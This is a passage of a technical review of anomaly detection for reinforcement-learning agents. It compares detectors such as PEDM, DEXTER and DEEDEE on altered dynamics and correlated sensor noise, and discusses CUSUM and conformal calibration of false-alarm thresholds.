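| HalfCheetah | 0.935 | 0.805 | 0.829 |
| Hopper | 0.948 | 0.787 | 0.836 |
| Walker2D | 0.926 | 0.805 | 0.867 |

Averaged over models, scores were 0.12 to 0.19 lower for dynamics anomalies than for sensory anomalies on every task. The cart task suggests a reason. A dead sensor changes the next reading by its full amount, while a changed mass or gravity acts through an acceleration over a short time step. RIQN scored at least 0.979 on sensory anomalies in every task except Walker2D, where it scored 0.740. The random forest scored 0.996 there, although it was the weakest model on the other six tasks. The two Walker2D scores may be mixed up in the published table.

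Danesh and Fern also tried predicting 10 and 20 steps ahead. This helped a lot with slowly drifting sensors, but one step was slightly better for dynamics anomalies, even though the gap in the cart example grows with the square of the time. A learned model that predicts many steps ahead uses its own predictions as input, so its errors can grow along with the gap. Prashant and colleagues report that predicting two steps ahead instead of one made their detector more accurate but increased its delay, so a modest horizon may be a reasonable compromise.

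The alarms were less useful than the AUROC suggests. Averaged over models, the detection delay for dynamics anomalies was 5.3 to 7.5 steps, and 10% to 18% of normal steps raised a false alarm. On CartPole the figures were 6.8 steps and 18%. A detector that raised alarms at random on 18% of steps would take 5.6 steps on average to raise its first. The comparison is rough because real alarms tend to cluster, but a short delay means little when false alarms are this frequent. Danesh and Fern themselves call for false-alarm rates orders of magnitude lower.

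### PEDM

PEDM (Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model) is a transition detector that Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. It learns the normal P and checks each transition against it. It works as follows:

1. Run the trained policy in the normal environment and record the transitions (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).
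2. Draw several random samples of these transitions, with replacement, and train one neural network on each. For a given state and action, each network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state. Its variance reflects how random the environment is, while disagreement between the networks reflects a shortage of data.
3. While the agent runs, feed s_t and a_t to every network and draw candidate next states ŝ_1, …, ŝ_n from their distributions.
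4. When the actual next state arrives, compute the distance to the nearest candidate, S_t = min_i ‖ŝ_i − s_{t+1}‖.
5. Raise an alarm if S_t exceeds a threshold set on normal transitions.

Suppose a lander with a vertical velocity of −0.50 fires its main engine, which normally takes the velocity to −0.48. The candidates for the next velocity might be −0.483, −0.481, −0.480, −0.479 and −0.477. In normal flight, the actual value lies within about 0.001 of one of them. If the engine has lost half its power, the next velocity is −0.505, which is 0.022 from the nearest candidate. A per-input detector would not flag this change, because −0.505 is an ordinary velocity on its own.

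Taking the minimum error over the candidates makes sense when a state and an action have several normal outcomes. If a ball bounces to −1 or +1 with equal probability, the average prediction is 0, which is always wrong by 1, but at least one of a handful of candidates will usually be close to the actual outcome. In states with little training data, however, the candidates may vary widely, and one may be close to the actual state by chance. PEDM can then give a low score where its model is least reliable.

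Nasvytis and colleagues summarise the original PEDM results, in which Haider and colleagues altered gravity, body velocities and similar quantities in CartPole, HalfCheetah and two robot-arm tasks, Reacher and Pusher, and compared detectors by AUROC. PEDM beat the other detectors on almost all of these tests. It tied with RIQN on Danesh and Fern's benchmark, but RIQN did significantly worse on Haider and colleagues' tests. In Mittag and colleagues' 2026 comparison, PEDM was still the best of the detectors published by others.

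Nasvytis and colleagues then ran PEDM on two of the tasks with minor and severe versions of five changes.

| Change | CartPole, minor | CartPole, severe | Reacher, minor | Reacher, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions multiplied by a factor | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Noise added to actions | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Constant added to actions | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Body masses multiplied by a factor | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
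| Added force | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

PEDM detected nine of the ten severe changes with an AUROC of at least 0.90. Its mean AUROC for the minor changes was 0.65, about the same as in the cart example after one step, when the gap is half an error width. A transition detector measures changes in dynamics, but the prediction error from a small change can be hard to distinguish from the detector's normal errors.

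A test by the PEDM group favors transition detectors much less. In their 2024 paper, Haider and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target, and it succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes. When they made the box 20 times heavier, it succeeded in 82 of 100. The arm's 25 observed numbers describe how the gripper and the box move and where the target is, but not how heavy the box is. PEDM reached an AUROC of 0.78, a recurrent predictor 0.77, and a per-input detector, which measured the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded ones, 0.76. Across all five variants of the task, PEDM and the per-input detector both averaged 0.90.

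The labels are part of the explanation. Every step of an episode with a heavy box counted as anomalous, even the steps before the gripper touched the box, when nothing in the history differed from normal, so no detector could score perfectly. After contact, a heavy box may well slip or lag behind the gripper, and its unusual position and speed are visible in single observations. In the variant where the box started near the edge of the table, the dynamics were normal and only the states were unfamiliar. The per-input detector scored 0.83 there and PEDM scored 0.77.

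### What counts as an out-of-distribution transition

Prashant and colleagues wanted a definition that covers both unfamiliar states and changed dynamics. They call execution state-based out-of-distribution when the agent reaches a state that it met too rarely in training, and environment-based when the transition probabilities differ from those of the training environment. Let T_train be the transition probabilities that the agent experienced in training, T_deploy those in use, Π the policy and δ a tolerance. Their starting point is that a transition from s_1 to s_2 is out-of-distribution if

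Pr( T_train(s_2 | s_1, Π(s_1)) ≠ T_deploy(s_2 | s_1, Π(s_1)) ) > δ

The action is always the one the policy chooses, so the condition ignores altered effects of actions that the policy never takes. This fits the limit on what any detector can find. T_train describes the agent's experience rather than the true dynamics, so a state it hardly visited can also meet the condition. But Prashant and colleagues also want to flag states in which the outcome is highly random even in training, and the first condition leaves those out. Their final version compares the state that actually follows with the one expected from training:

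Pr( E[s | s_1, Π(s_1)] ≠ s_2 ) > δ

Taken literally, this condition is too broad. If a normal step moves an agent left or right with equal probability, the expected position is in the middle, where the agent never lands, so every normal transition counts as out-of-distribution. For discrete states, the condition uses the most frequent outcome instead of the expected value, which would still flag half of these steps. The first condition is closer to the usual meaning of "out-of-distribution", which is a difference from the training distribution.

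The COTD detector replaces the strict inequality with a graded measure, reconstruction error. Five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it, learn to reconstruct s_2 given s_1. They reconstruct frequent transitions well and rare ones badly. COTD raises an alarm when the errors are large compared with those on normal transitions, using a threshold with a statistical guarantee.

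Prashant and colleagues compared detectors on episodes with randomly altered physics, such as Pendulum with gravity between 0.1 and 50 instead of 10. UBOOD and the DropConnect detector compute uncertainty from a single observation, while PEDM and COTD score transitions.

| Task | UBOOD | DropConnect | PEDM | COTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.583 | 0.548 | 0.632 | 0.714 |
| Ant | 0.376 | 0.641 | 0.853 | 0.860 |
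| Pendulum | 0.614 | 0.625 | 0.700 | 0.696 |
| CartPole | 0.669 | 0.750 | 0.647 | 0.737 |

Averaged over the four tasks, UBOOD scores 0.56, DropConnect 0.64, PEDM 0.71 and COTD 0.75. The gap is largest on Ant. On CartPole a per-input detector did best, perhaps because a single observation can show a falling pole. All the scores would probably be higher for a fixed, large change, because some random settings lie close to the training values.

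### Stacked frames and recurrent policies

Many agents receive some history. Atari agents usually get the last four frames stacked as one input, so they can tell which way a ball is moving, and some policies have a recurrent layer that summarises earlier observations. Running a per-input detector on the stack or on the policy's memory might seem to solve the problem without a separate model of the dynamics.

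A stack does remove the strict impossibility after the first step. Two successive positions on the circular track are enough to expose the reversed motor, and a detector fitted to pairs of positions could find it. But a density score on a pair of states contains more than the transition:

−log p(s, s′) = −log p(s) − log p(s′ | s)

The first term measures how unusual the starting state is, and only the second concerns the dynamics. Suppose the state has eight Gaussian coordinates and, after the fault begins, the next state is off by three standard deviations of the normal prediction error in one of them. This adds 9 to the squared Mahalanobis distance on average. The transition term alone normally has a standard deviation of 4, so the change stands out by 2.3 standard deviations. Each additional normal frame adds variation unrelated to the fault, so the standard deviation rises to 5.7 for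 a pair of states and 8 for a stack of four, which reduces the change to 1.1 standard deviations.

A short stack may also leave out the part of the history that matters. A detector given only four readings of the moving cart, all after onset, has no record of the cart's speed at the first reading, so it has to estimate position, speed and acceleration from the same noisy readings. The estimated accelerations for the two masses then differ by 1.0 standard error, for an AUROC of about 0.76. If the four readings are the first after onset and the detector is also given the fact that the cart started from rest, the last reading alone gives a gap of 8 error widths. Eight readings would give a difference of 6.5 standard errors without any information about the start.

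A recurrent policy can remember for longer, but training shapes its memory for choosing actions. If the cart's mass never changed in training, the policy needs to estimate the cart's current position and speed, but training does not encourage it to retain evidence about the mass. In a task where carts start from many positions and speeds, the heavy cart's position and speed match those of some normal cart. The better the memory recovers the current state, the more exactly the argument about onset applies to it.

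To test the value of memory, Danesh and Fern replaced RIQN's recurrent layer with a window of past observations. For predictions one step ahead, the AUROC averaged over all eight anomaly types fell from 0.890 to 0.783 on Acrobot and from 0.865 to 0.798 on Ant. Some tuning of the windowed version didn't close the gap. But Acrobot's observation already contains the angles and speeds of both links, which, together with the policy's action, are enough to predict normal motion. The drop on Acrobot must therefore come at least partly from how well the two networks learned, and a better network without recurrence might match RIQN.

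Mittag and colleagues tested detectors on a small version of the Atari game Breakout, with four stacked frames as the input. The Mahalanobis score, which is computed per input, reached an AUROC of 0.797. PEDM, which scores transitions, reached 0.805, and Mittag and colleagues' own transition detector reached 0.909. Their detector averages its scores over the last 20 steps, which raised its AUROC by 0.040 for changes of medium strength across the whole benchmark. Three of the four anomaly types in the Breakout comparison corrupted the observations, and the fourth, a control that sticks, changed what the agent's actions did. The result is therefore weak evidence about changes in dynamics, but it shows that a transition score on stacked frames can have almost no advantage over a per-input one.

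## Anomalies that lie in the order of observations

Stacked frames and one-step predictions can catch a change in how one observation follows the last. But some anomalies appear only over a longer sequence, while neighbouring observations still look normal. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of dust or a smudge on a robot's camera lens, which produces a run of similar errors instead of random ones.

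The simplest case is a sensor that measures a constant quantity, so its readings are pure noise. In normal operation, each reading x_t is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Engineers call such independent noise white noise. At onset, each reading starts to depend on the one before:

x_t = 0.95 x_{t−1} + e_t

The term e_t is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, which keeps the variance of x_t at 1. Each reading on its own therefore has the same distribution as before, so any per-input score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The two kinds of noise still look very different on a plot, because the typical jump from one reading to the next is 1.41 for white noise and 0.32 for the correlated noise.

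### Adding up evidence

The evidence that a reading gives for correlated noise is its log-likelihood ratio between correlated and white noise. Both densities are Gaussian, so the ratio works out as

ℓ_t = −½ ln(1 − 0.95²) − (x_t − 0.95 x_{t−1})² / (2 · 0.0975) + x_t² / 2

The first term is 1.16. If the noise is correlated, the two squared terms each average ½, so they cancel and leave 1.16 nats of evidence per step. One nat multiplies the odds by 2.72. If the noise is white, x_t often lands far from 0.95 x_{t−1}, and the average is −8.09 nats per step.

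In 1945 Abraham Wald published a test that adds up this evidence as the data arrive. It chooses correlated noise when the running sum reaches an upper boundary, chooses white noise when the sum reaches a lower one, and otherwise takes another reading. The tolerable error rates determine the boundaries, which are about ln 1000 = 6.91 and −6.91 for an error rate of one in a thousand in each direction. At 1.16 nats per step, correlated noise needs about six steps to reach the upper boundary. White noise usually reaches the lower one within a step or two, because a single large jump is strong evidence against a correlation of 0.95.

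Wald's test assumes that the noise was of one kind from the start, which is a problem for an agent whose sensor fails midway. After 100 steps of white noise the sum would be near −809 if the test kept running, and correlated readings would need about 700 steps just to bring it back to zero. CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ℓ_t), with an alarm when W_t reaches the threshold

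The table follows CUSUM through an invented sequence. The reading before step 1 was 0.3.

| Step | Noise | Reading | Evidence | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | −1.1 | −8.07 | 0 |
| 2 | White | 0.8 | −15.97 | 0 |
| 3 | Correlated | 0.6 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 4 | Correlated | 0.9 | 1.01 | 2.22 |
| 5 | Correlated | 1.1 | 1.46 | 3.68 |
| 6 | Correlated | 1.0 | 1.65 | 5.34 |
| 7 | Correlated | 1.3 | 1.38 | 6.72 |
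| 8 | Correlated | 0.9 | 0.99 | 7.71 |

The total passes 6.91 at the sixth correlated reading. No reading is more than 1.3 from zero, so a detector that checks each input separately would not have raised an alarm.

Six steps is a rough average. The expected evidence from the next reading is 0.71 nats if the last reading was 0 and 2.52 nats if it was 2, so a run that starts near zero takes longer to detect.

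*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), gives the general rule. If the tolerable false-alarm rate is α per step, the threshold is |ln α|, and the delay is roughly |ln α| divided by the average evidence per step after the change. A threshold of ln 1000 means at most one false alarm per 1,000 normal steps on average. In the survey's example, the mean of the readings moves from 0 to 0.1 at step 500, a shift too small to see on a plot. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised an alarm 60 steps after the change, whereas a threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at step 112.

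For small false-alarm rates, no method can have a much shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. Gary Lorden proved this for independent readings in 1971, the first optimality result of its kind according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) notes that George Moustakides and Ya'acov Ritov later showed CUSUM to be exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion. For dependent readings, the approximate result still holds under some technical conditions if each ratio compares the probabilities of the new reading given the earlier ones. The formula for ℓ_t does this, since it uses x_{t−1}.

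Weaker correlations are much harder to detect. With the variance fixed at 1, a correlation of φ gives, on average, −½ ln(1 − φ²) nats of evidence per step.

| Correlation with the last reading | Evidence per step | Steps to reach ln 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 338 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 48 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 1.16 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 4 |

These delays assume that the detector knows the correlation in advance. If a CUSUM is built for 0.95 but the true value is 0.5, the average evidence is −3.2 nats per step, so the total keeps falling back to zero and an alarm is unlikely. The total rises on average only if the true correlation is above about 0.83. As a remedy, Xie and colleagues describe computing the total for every plausible value and taking the largest, but in general this needs far more computation. It also still requires a list of possible changes, which an engineer looking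 for unforeseen faults doesn't have.

### Correlated noise in three kinds of environment

Nasvytis and colleagues built tests around this kind of anomaly because earlier benchmarks had mostly used independent noise or constant changes such as altered gravity. Their noise comes from an autoregressive model, in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus fresh noise. They used three versions:

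- white noise, Y_t = e_t
- one-step correlation, Y_t = φ Y_{t−1} + e_t
- two-step correlation, Y_t = φ Y_{t−2} + e_t

They illustrate the noise with φ = 0.95. Every episode begins with white noise and switches to one of the correlated versions at a random step, so a detector can't succeed just by detecting noise.

The three environment families differ in where the noise enters. In ARTS (Autoregressive Time Series), the agent's only observation is a single number, the noise itself. ARNO (Autoregressive Noised Observation) adds noise to the agent's sensory readings, while ARNS (Autoregressive Noised State) adds it to the state, so it affects the dynamics. ARNO covers CartPole, Acrobot and Reacher. ARNS covers the same tasks except Acrobot, which Nasvytis and colleagues left out because noise in its state tended to increase the agent's reward.

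The three noise levels were chosen by their effect on the agent. Light noise reduced an agent's reward by about 1%, medium noise by 25% and strong noise by 50%, even after the agent had trained with white noise of that strength.

### DEXTER

DEXTER (Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations) is the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues designed for these tests. It works on the last ten observations and treats each coordinate of the observation as a separate time series:

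1. Cut normal episodes into windows of ten steps.
2. For each coordinate, compute a long list of statistics for every window with the software library tsfresh. They include the median, the number of peaks, the correlation between values a given number of steps apart, and measures of the frequencies in the signal.
3. Fit an isolation forest to the statistics of each coordinate.
4. While the agent runs, compute the same statistics for the latest ten steps, score them with each forest, and average the scores over the coordinates.

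An isolation forest is a set of random decision trees. Each tree repeatedly picks a statistic and splits the data at a random cut-off between that statistic's lowest and highest values. A point far from the others ends up alone after fewer splits than a typical point, so points that take fewer splits on average get higher anomaly scores. The method can be trained without examples of anomalies.

DEXTER doesn't use the agent's actions. Because it treats each coordinate separately, it also can't detect a change in how two coordinates relate. Its advantage over PEDM, which scores one transition at a time, is that correlation within a window directly affects many of the statistics DEXTER computes.

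Nasvytis and colleagues also tested OCD, a statistical method for detecting shifts in the mean of many data streams at once. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over the three noise levels for ARNO and ARNS.

| Test | Correlation | PEDM | OCD | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise (ARTS) | One-step | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Pure noise (ARTS) | Two-step | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| CartPole, noisy observations | One-step | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
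| CartPole, noisy observations | Two-step | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Acrobot, noisy observations | One-step | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Acrobot, noisy observations | Two-step | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Reacher, noisy observations | One-step | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Reacher, noisy observations | Two-step | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| CartPole, noisy state | One-step | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| CartPole, noisy state | Two-step | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
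| Reacher, noisy state | One-step | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Reacher, noisy state | Two-step | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of the 32 individual tests. OCD did fairly well on pure noise even though the mean never changed, probably because correlated readings stay on one side of zero for a while and look like a shifted mean.

### Why PEDM detected one kind of correlation on Reacher

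PEDM scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on Reacher when the observation noise had a one-step correlation, and between 0.50 and 0.51 when it had a two-step correlation. PEDM compares each observation with a prediction from the previous observation and the action. Under one-step correlation, the noise in each observation depends on the noise in the previous one, so the pair that PEDM compares has a new joint distribution. Under two-step correlation, the noise depends on the noise two steps earlier, in an observation PEDM doesn't use, and the noise values in neighbouring observations are as independent as in white noise. PEDM could then detect the change only through the arm's reaction to earlier readings.

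On pure noise, PEDM missed the one-step correlation too. It learned from white noise, where the last value does not help predict the next, so its best prediction is the same distribution at every step. Its score then depends only on the new reading, which makes it a per-input detector. In Reacher, the arm moves little between steps, so the last reading does help predict the next.

The Reacher score is hard to interpret, though, because Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC. Suppose a model predicts that each reading will equal the last one. The noise in its prediction error is n_{t+1} − n_t, which is 4.5 times smaller for noise with a correlation of 0.95 than for white noise of the same variance. The correlated noise, which is the anomaly, therefore makes the error smaller, and the AUROC for a single coordinate is 0.14, which their rule converts to 0.86.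 An ordinary detector, which raises an alarm when the error is large, would miss the anomaly.

Their detection times suggest the opposite. PEDM+C, which feeds PEDM's scores into a CUSUM, took 18 to 21 steps on average to detect the anomalies in the same tests. By their description, the CUSUM total grows only when errors are above average, so the errors may have risen on Reacher. The paper doesn't explain why they would.

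When the noise enters the state instead, PEDM's problem is that its score is a distance, so it discards the direction of each prediction error. If wind pushes a robot arm slightly to the left ten times in a row, the ten prediction errors are of ordinary size, and only their common direction is unusual. A detector that added up signed errors might do much better with the same model.

### Was the variance held fixed?

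All of this assumes that the correlated noise is no larger than the white noise it replaces. Nasvytis and colleagues write that the anomaly changes the correlation of the noise but not its magnitude. The noise here could mean all of Y_t or only the fresh part e_t. In the second case, if e_t keeps a variance of 1 and φ is 0.95, the variance of Y_t grows to 10.3, and many single readings are far outside the normal range. A per-input detector that scores each reading by its distance from zero would then reach an AUROC of 0.81.

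The evidence per step would also be higher. *Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data* (2015) gives a formula for fresh noise of variance 1, by which a jump from no correlation to 0.95 yields 4.63 nats per step instead of 1.16.

Nasvytis and colleagues generated their noise with statsmodels, a Python library. The scale setting of its sampling function fixes the standard deviation of the new noise added at each step, so the total variance stays constant only if the user rescales the result. They seem to have done this, because PEDM scored about 0.50 both on pure noise and on the two-step correlation on Reacher. If the variance had grown tenfold, PEDM should have scored around 0.8 on pure noise and detected the correlation on Reacher as well.

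### DEXTER+C

DEXTER+C turns DEXTER's scores into alarms with a CUSUM. At each step it adds the current score minus the average score on normal data to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. Nasvytis and colleagues set the alarm threshold from held-out normal episodes so that 1% of them would raise a false alarm.

On pure noise, DEXTER+C took an average of 19.8 steps to raise an alarm for one-step correlation and 28.0 for two-step correlation. PEDM+C took 200.0, the value recorded when an episode ends without an alarm. False alarms in 1% of 200-step episodes amount to about one per 20,000 steps. At that rate, a CUSUM designed for a known correlation of 0.95 would need about 8.5 steps, so DEXTER+C's generality makes its delay two to three times as long.

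Nasvytis and colleagues call CUSUM information-theoretically optimal, but the proofs concern sums of log-likelihood ratios, and an isolation forest's score is not a log-likelihood ratio. Under normal conditions, a sum of log-likelihood ratios falls steadily. DEXTER+C subtracts a value equal to the average score, so its sum has no downward trend and can move far from zero without any anomaly. The published procedure also resets negative sums to zero in the test but not when it computes the threshold. For a sum without a trend, this raises the share of normal episodes that trigger an alarm from 1% to roughly 2%.

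### Abrupt changes

On the severe changes to the dynamics of CartPole and Reacher, DEXTER had a mean AUROC of 0.65, against 0.93 for PEDM. It scored higher than PEDM only on Reacher with altered body masses, by 0.73 to 0.56. On the minor changes, where PEDM had done poorly, DEXTER averaged 0.74 and scored higher in nine cases out of ten.

Nasvytis and colleagues say they expected this because DEXTER needs a longer stretch of data. That would explain a slow alarm, but not why DEXTER scored higher on the minor version of a change than on the severe one in nine cases out of ten. The AUROC compares steps after onset with steps before it, so one possible reason is that DEXTER's score drifts over a normal episode, for example because the arm starts far from its target and then settles. This drift would raise the AUROC, and severe changes might disrupt it.

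The alarm results are similar for CartPole, where PEDM+C took 1.1 to 2.9 steps to detect severe changes and DEXTER+C took 50 to 200. On Reacher, PEDM+C took 53 steps for one severe change and 192 to 201 for the other four, although PEDM's AUROC was at least 0.95 on four of the five. Either the threshold was far too high, or some of the errors fell after onset and the reporting rule hid the drop. Either way, a high AUROC didn't lead to a working alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors, which seems sensible because their strengths differ so much.

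### DEEDEE

DEXTER's library computes 794 statistics per window and coordinate. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced them with two and kept the rest of the method, including the ten-step windows and the isolation forests. One statistic is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value x_w is to the w − 1 values before it:

k = s · exp(−d / σ²),  d = Σ_{i<w} (x_w − x_i)²

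They set s to 1.5 and tuned σ on 100 validation episodes. The value of s shouldn't matter, because an isolation forest picks its cut-offs between the lowest and highest values, so rescaling them does not affect the result.

DEEDEE is fast because it uses only two statistics. Training on 45 episodes of Pusher took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. The next table gives each detector's mean AUROC over all six combinations of noise level and correlation, and includes versions of DEEDEE with only one statistic.

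| Test | DEXTER | DEEDEE | Mean only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, noisy observations | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Reacher, noisy observations | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| CartPole, noisy state | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Reacher, noisy state | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

DEEDEE scored 0.05 higher than DEXTER on average with noisy observations and 0.09 higher with a noisy state. Aljaafari and colleagues write that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests with noisy observations, but in their figures PEDM is ahead in one of them, 0.87 to 0.82, on Reacher with strong one-step noise. In seven of these 12 tests, the similarity statistic alone scored the same as DEEDEE.

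Aljaafari and colleagues find it interesting that both statistics detect correlations over time although neither is related to time. In the pure-noise example, the mean of a window doesn't depend on the order of its ten values, but it does depend on which values are in the window. Ten independent readings largely cancel out, so their mean has a standard deviation of 0.32. Ten consecutive readings with a correlation of 0.95 stay close together, so the standard deviation of their mean is 0.92. Scoring each window by how far its mean lies from zero gives an AUROC of 0.79. The sum d in the similarity statistic differs even more clearly, averaging 18 for white noise and 3.9 for correlated noise. Shuffling a whole episode before cutting it into windows would remove both signals. DEEDEE therefore depends heavily on time through the window, even though it doesn't model how one observation leads to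 the next.

The evidence that two statistics are enough is weaker for abrupt changes. On Reacher, DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72 on the five severe changes, far below PEDM on four of them. Its score was the same for the minor and severe versions of four of the five changes. A detector that responds to the anomaly should do better when the anomaly is larger, so the score may reflect something else, such as the time within the episode. Some of the published figures also look miscopied. DEXTER's scores for altered body masses on Reacher appear as 0.85 and 0.88, the same as on Pusher, but Nasvytis and colleagues reported 0.71 and 0.73.

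On LunarLander, windowed statistics also did well against the opposite fault, in which readings lose their normal order. When Mittag and colleagues shuffled some of the readings in time, a detector using windowed statistics reached an AUROC of 0.999. A CUSUM on a generic measure of deviation averaged 0.495 over their nine anomalies. CUSUM adds up scores over time, which helps only if the scores contain evidence of the anomaly.

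A windowed detector also misses dependence between steps too far apart to fit in one window. Suppose each noise value depends on the one 15 steps earlier, x_t = 0.95 x_{t−15} + e_t, with the variance again fixed at 1. Any ten consecutive values are then independent, as in white noise, so DEXTER and DEEDEE would both have an AUROC of 0.5 on pure noise. A detector that remembers at least 15 steps could still get 1.16 nats of evidence per step.

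## False alarms when observations are not independent

Dependence over time also changes how false alarms are distributed across normal data. If an engineer sets a per-input detector's threshold so that 5% of normal inputs raise an alarm, that 5% is a rate per step. The rate per episode usually matters more, because one false alarm can stop a robot or hand control to a backup system.

### From steps to episodes

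In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues ran episodes of up to 500 steps. With a false alarm rate of 5% per step, a clean episode of that length has 25 false alarms on average. If the steps were independent, the chance of no alarm would be 0.95^500, or about 7 in a trillion. Under the same assumption, keeping 95% of clean episodes free of alarms would require a rate p per step such that (1 − p)^500 = 0.95, or about 1 in 10,000.

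Scores at neighbouring steps are similar, though, so alarms come in runs. Suppose the score is Gaussian and each value has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before. The average number of alarms is still 25, because correlation doesn't affect averages, but almost everything else about the alarms changes. The figures for correlated scores are approximate.

| Clean episode of 500 steps | Independent scores | Correlation 0.95 |
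|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms at 5% per step | 25 | 25 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 5 | 20 |
| Average length of a run of alarms | 1.05 steps | 3.9 steps |
| Episodes without any alarm | 7 in a trillion | 3% |
| Rate per step that keeps 95% of episodes quiet | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

Correlation therefore helps, but not nearly enough to make a 5% rate per step usable. It also makes the threshold harder to set, because 500 correlated scores contain less information than 500 independent ones. For the mean of a series with correlation φ from step to step, n values are worth about

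n_eff = n (1 − φ) / (1 + φ)

independent ones. With φ = 0.95, the 500 steps of an episode count as about 13. Mittag and colleagues fitted their detectors on 30 clean episodes, which sounds like 15,000 data points but would count as about 385 at this correlation.

The formula applies to the mean score. For the share of scores above the 5% threshold, 500 steps count as about 29 independent steps, because changes in a score that stays above the threshold affect the mean but not the share. A false-alarm rate measured on 30 episodes would then have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, four times what 15,000 independent steps would give. Estimates are less reliable for rarer scores. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, only four or five of the 15,000 steps exceed the threshold, and they may all come from one or two episodes.

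### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration adjusts the usual threshold from held-out normal data to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most α, whatever the shape of the score distribution. With n held-out scores, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 scores and α = 5%, it is the 95th smallest.

The proof assumes only that the new normal score is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that reordering the 100 scores doesn't change their joint probability. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

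Steps within an episode are not exchangeable. A lander's first observation is always high above the pad and its last is usually on the ground, and shuffling them would give an impossible flight. How much this costs depends on what the guarantee is for. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, showed that the loss is small if one only wants to judge the next single point of a long, stable series. In terms of alarms, their bound for a detector that scores one point at a time is

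Pr(false alarm at step n + 1) ≤ α + min_τ [τ / (n + 1) + 2β(τ)]

where β(τ) measures how much two parts of the series still depend on each other when τ steps separate them. For the Gaussian series with correlation 0.95, a target of 5% becomes at most about 6% after 15,000 calibration steps, but only at most 21% after 500. Barber and Pananjady also proved that some series really do lose this much, up to a constant factor, so no better general bound of this form exists.

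*Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (2024) considers thinning, which means calibrating on only every Kth step. If consecutive scores have a correlation of 0.95, scores 60 steps apart have a correlation of only about 0.05. But thinning leaves 1/K as many scores, and in the paper's first analysis this loss cancels out the benefit of lower correlation.

Neither result gives a false-alarm rate for an episode. A detector can have exactly the specified 5% chance of a false alarm at each step and still raise at least one in 97% of clean episodes.

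### One number per episode

Whole episodes can be exchangeable even though their steps are not. If the policy and environment stay fixed, and each episode starts from a fresh draw of the same starting distribution, the episodes are independent of one another. Conformal calibration can therefore be applied to the highest score from each episode. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, justifies its thresholds this way.

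In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) state the rule as a theorem for independent episodes. Given M clean episodes, the threshold γ is the ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest of their maximum scores. The probability that a new clean episode raises any false alarm is then at most δ. An episode raises an alarm exactly when its maximum score exceeds γ, so correlation between steps does not affect this bound.

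The threshold's position among the M episode maxima can't be higher than M, so M must be at least 1/δ − 1. Guaranteeing false alarms in at most 5% of episodes takes 19 clean episodes, with the highest of the 19 maxima as the threshold, and guaranteeing at most 1% takes 99. Each episode counts once, however many steps it has. DEXTER+C's target of false alarms in 1% of episodes would need at least 99 held-out episodes to be a guarantee.

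Robotics researchers often have few successful runs for setting a threshold. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) set its threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from 10 successful runs of a robot pushing a chair. The lowest false alarm rate that 10 runs can guarantee is 1 in 11, or 9%, whatever percentile is chosen. In the test, the detector raised a false alarm in 1 of 10 successful runs and caught 8 of 10 failures.

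*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the "+ 1" in the rule, so it calls its false-alarm rate approximate. This makes little difference for large samples. But with 20 episodes and a 5% target, it sets the threshold at the second-highest maximum, which only guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 9.5%.

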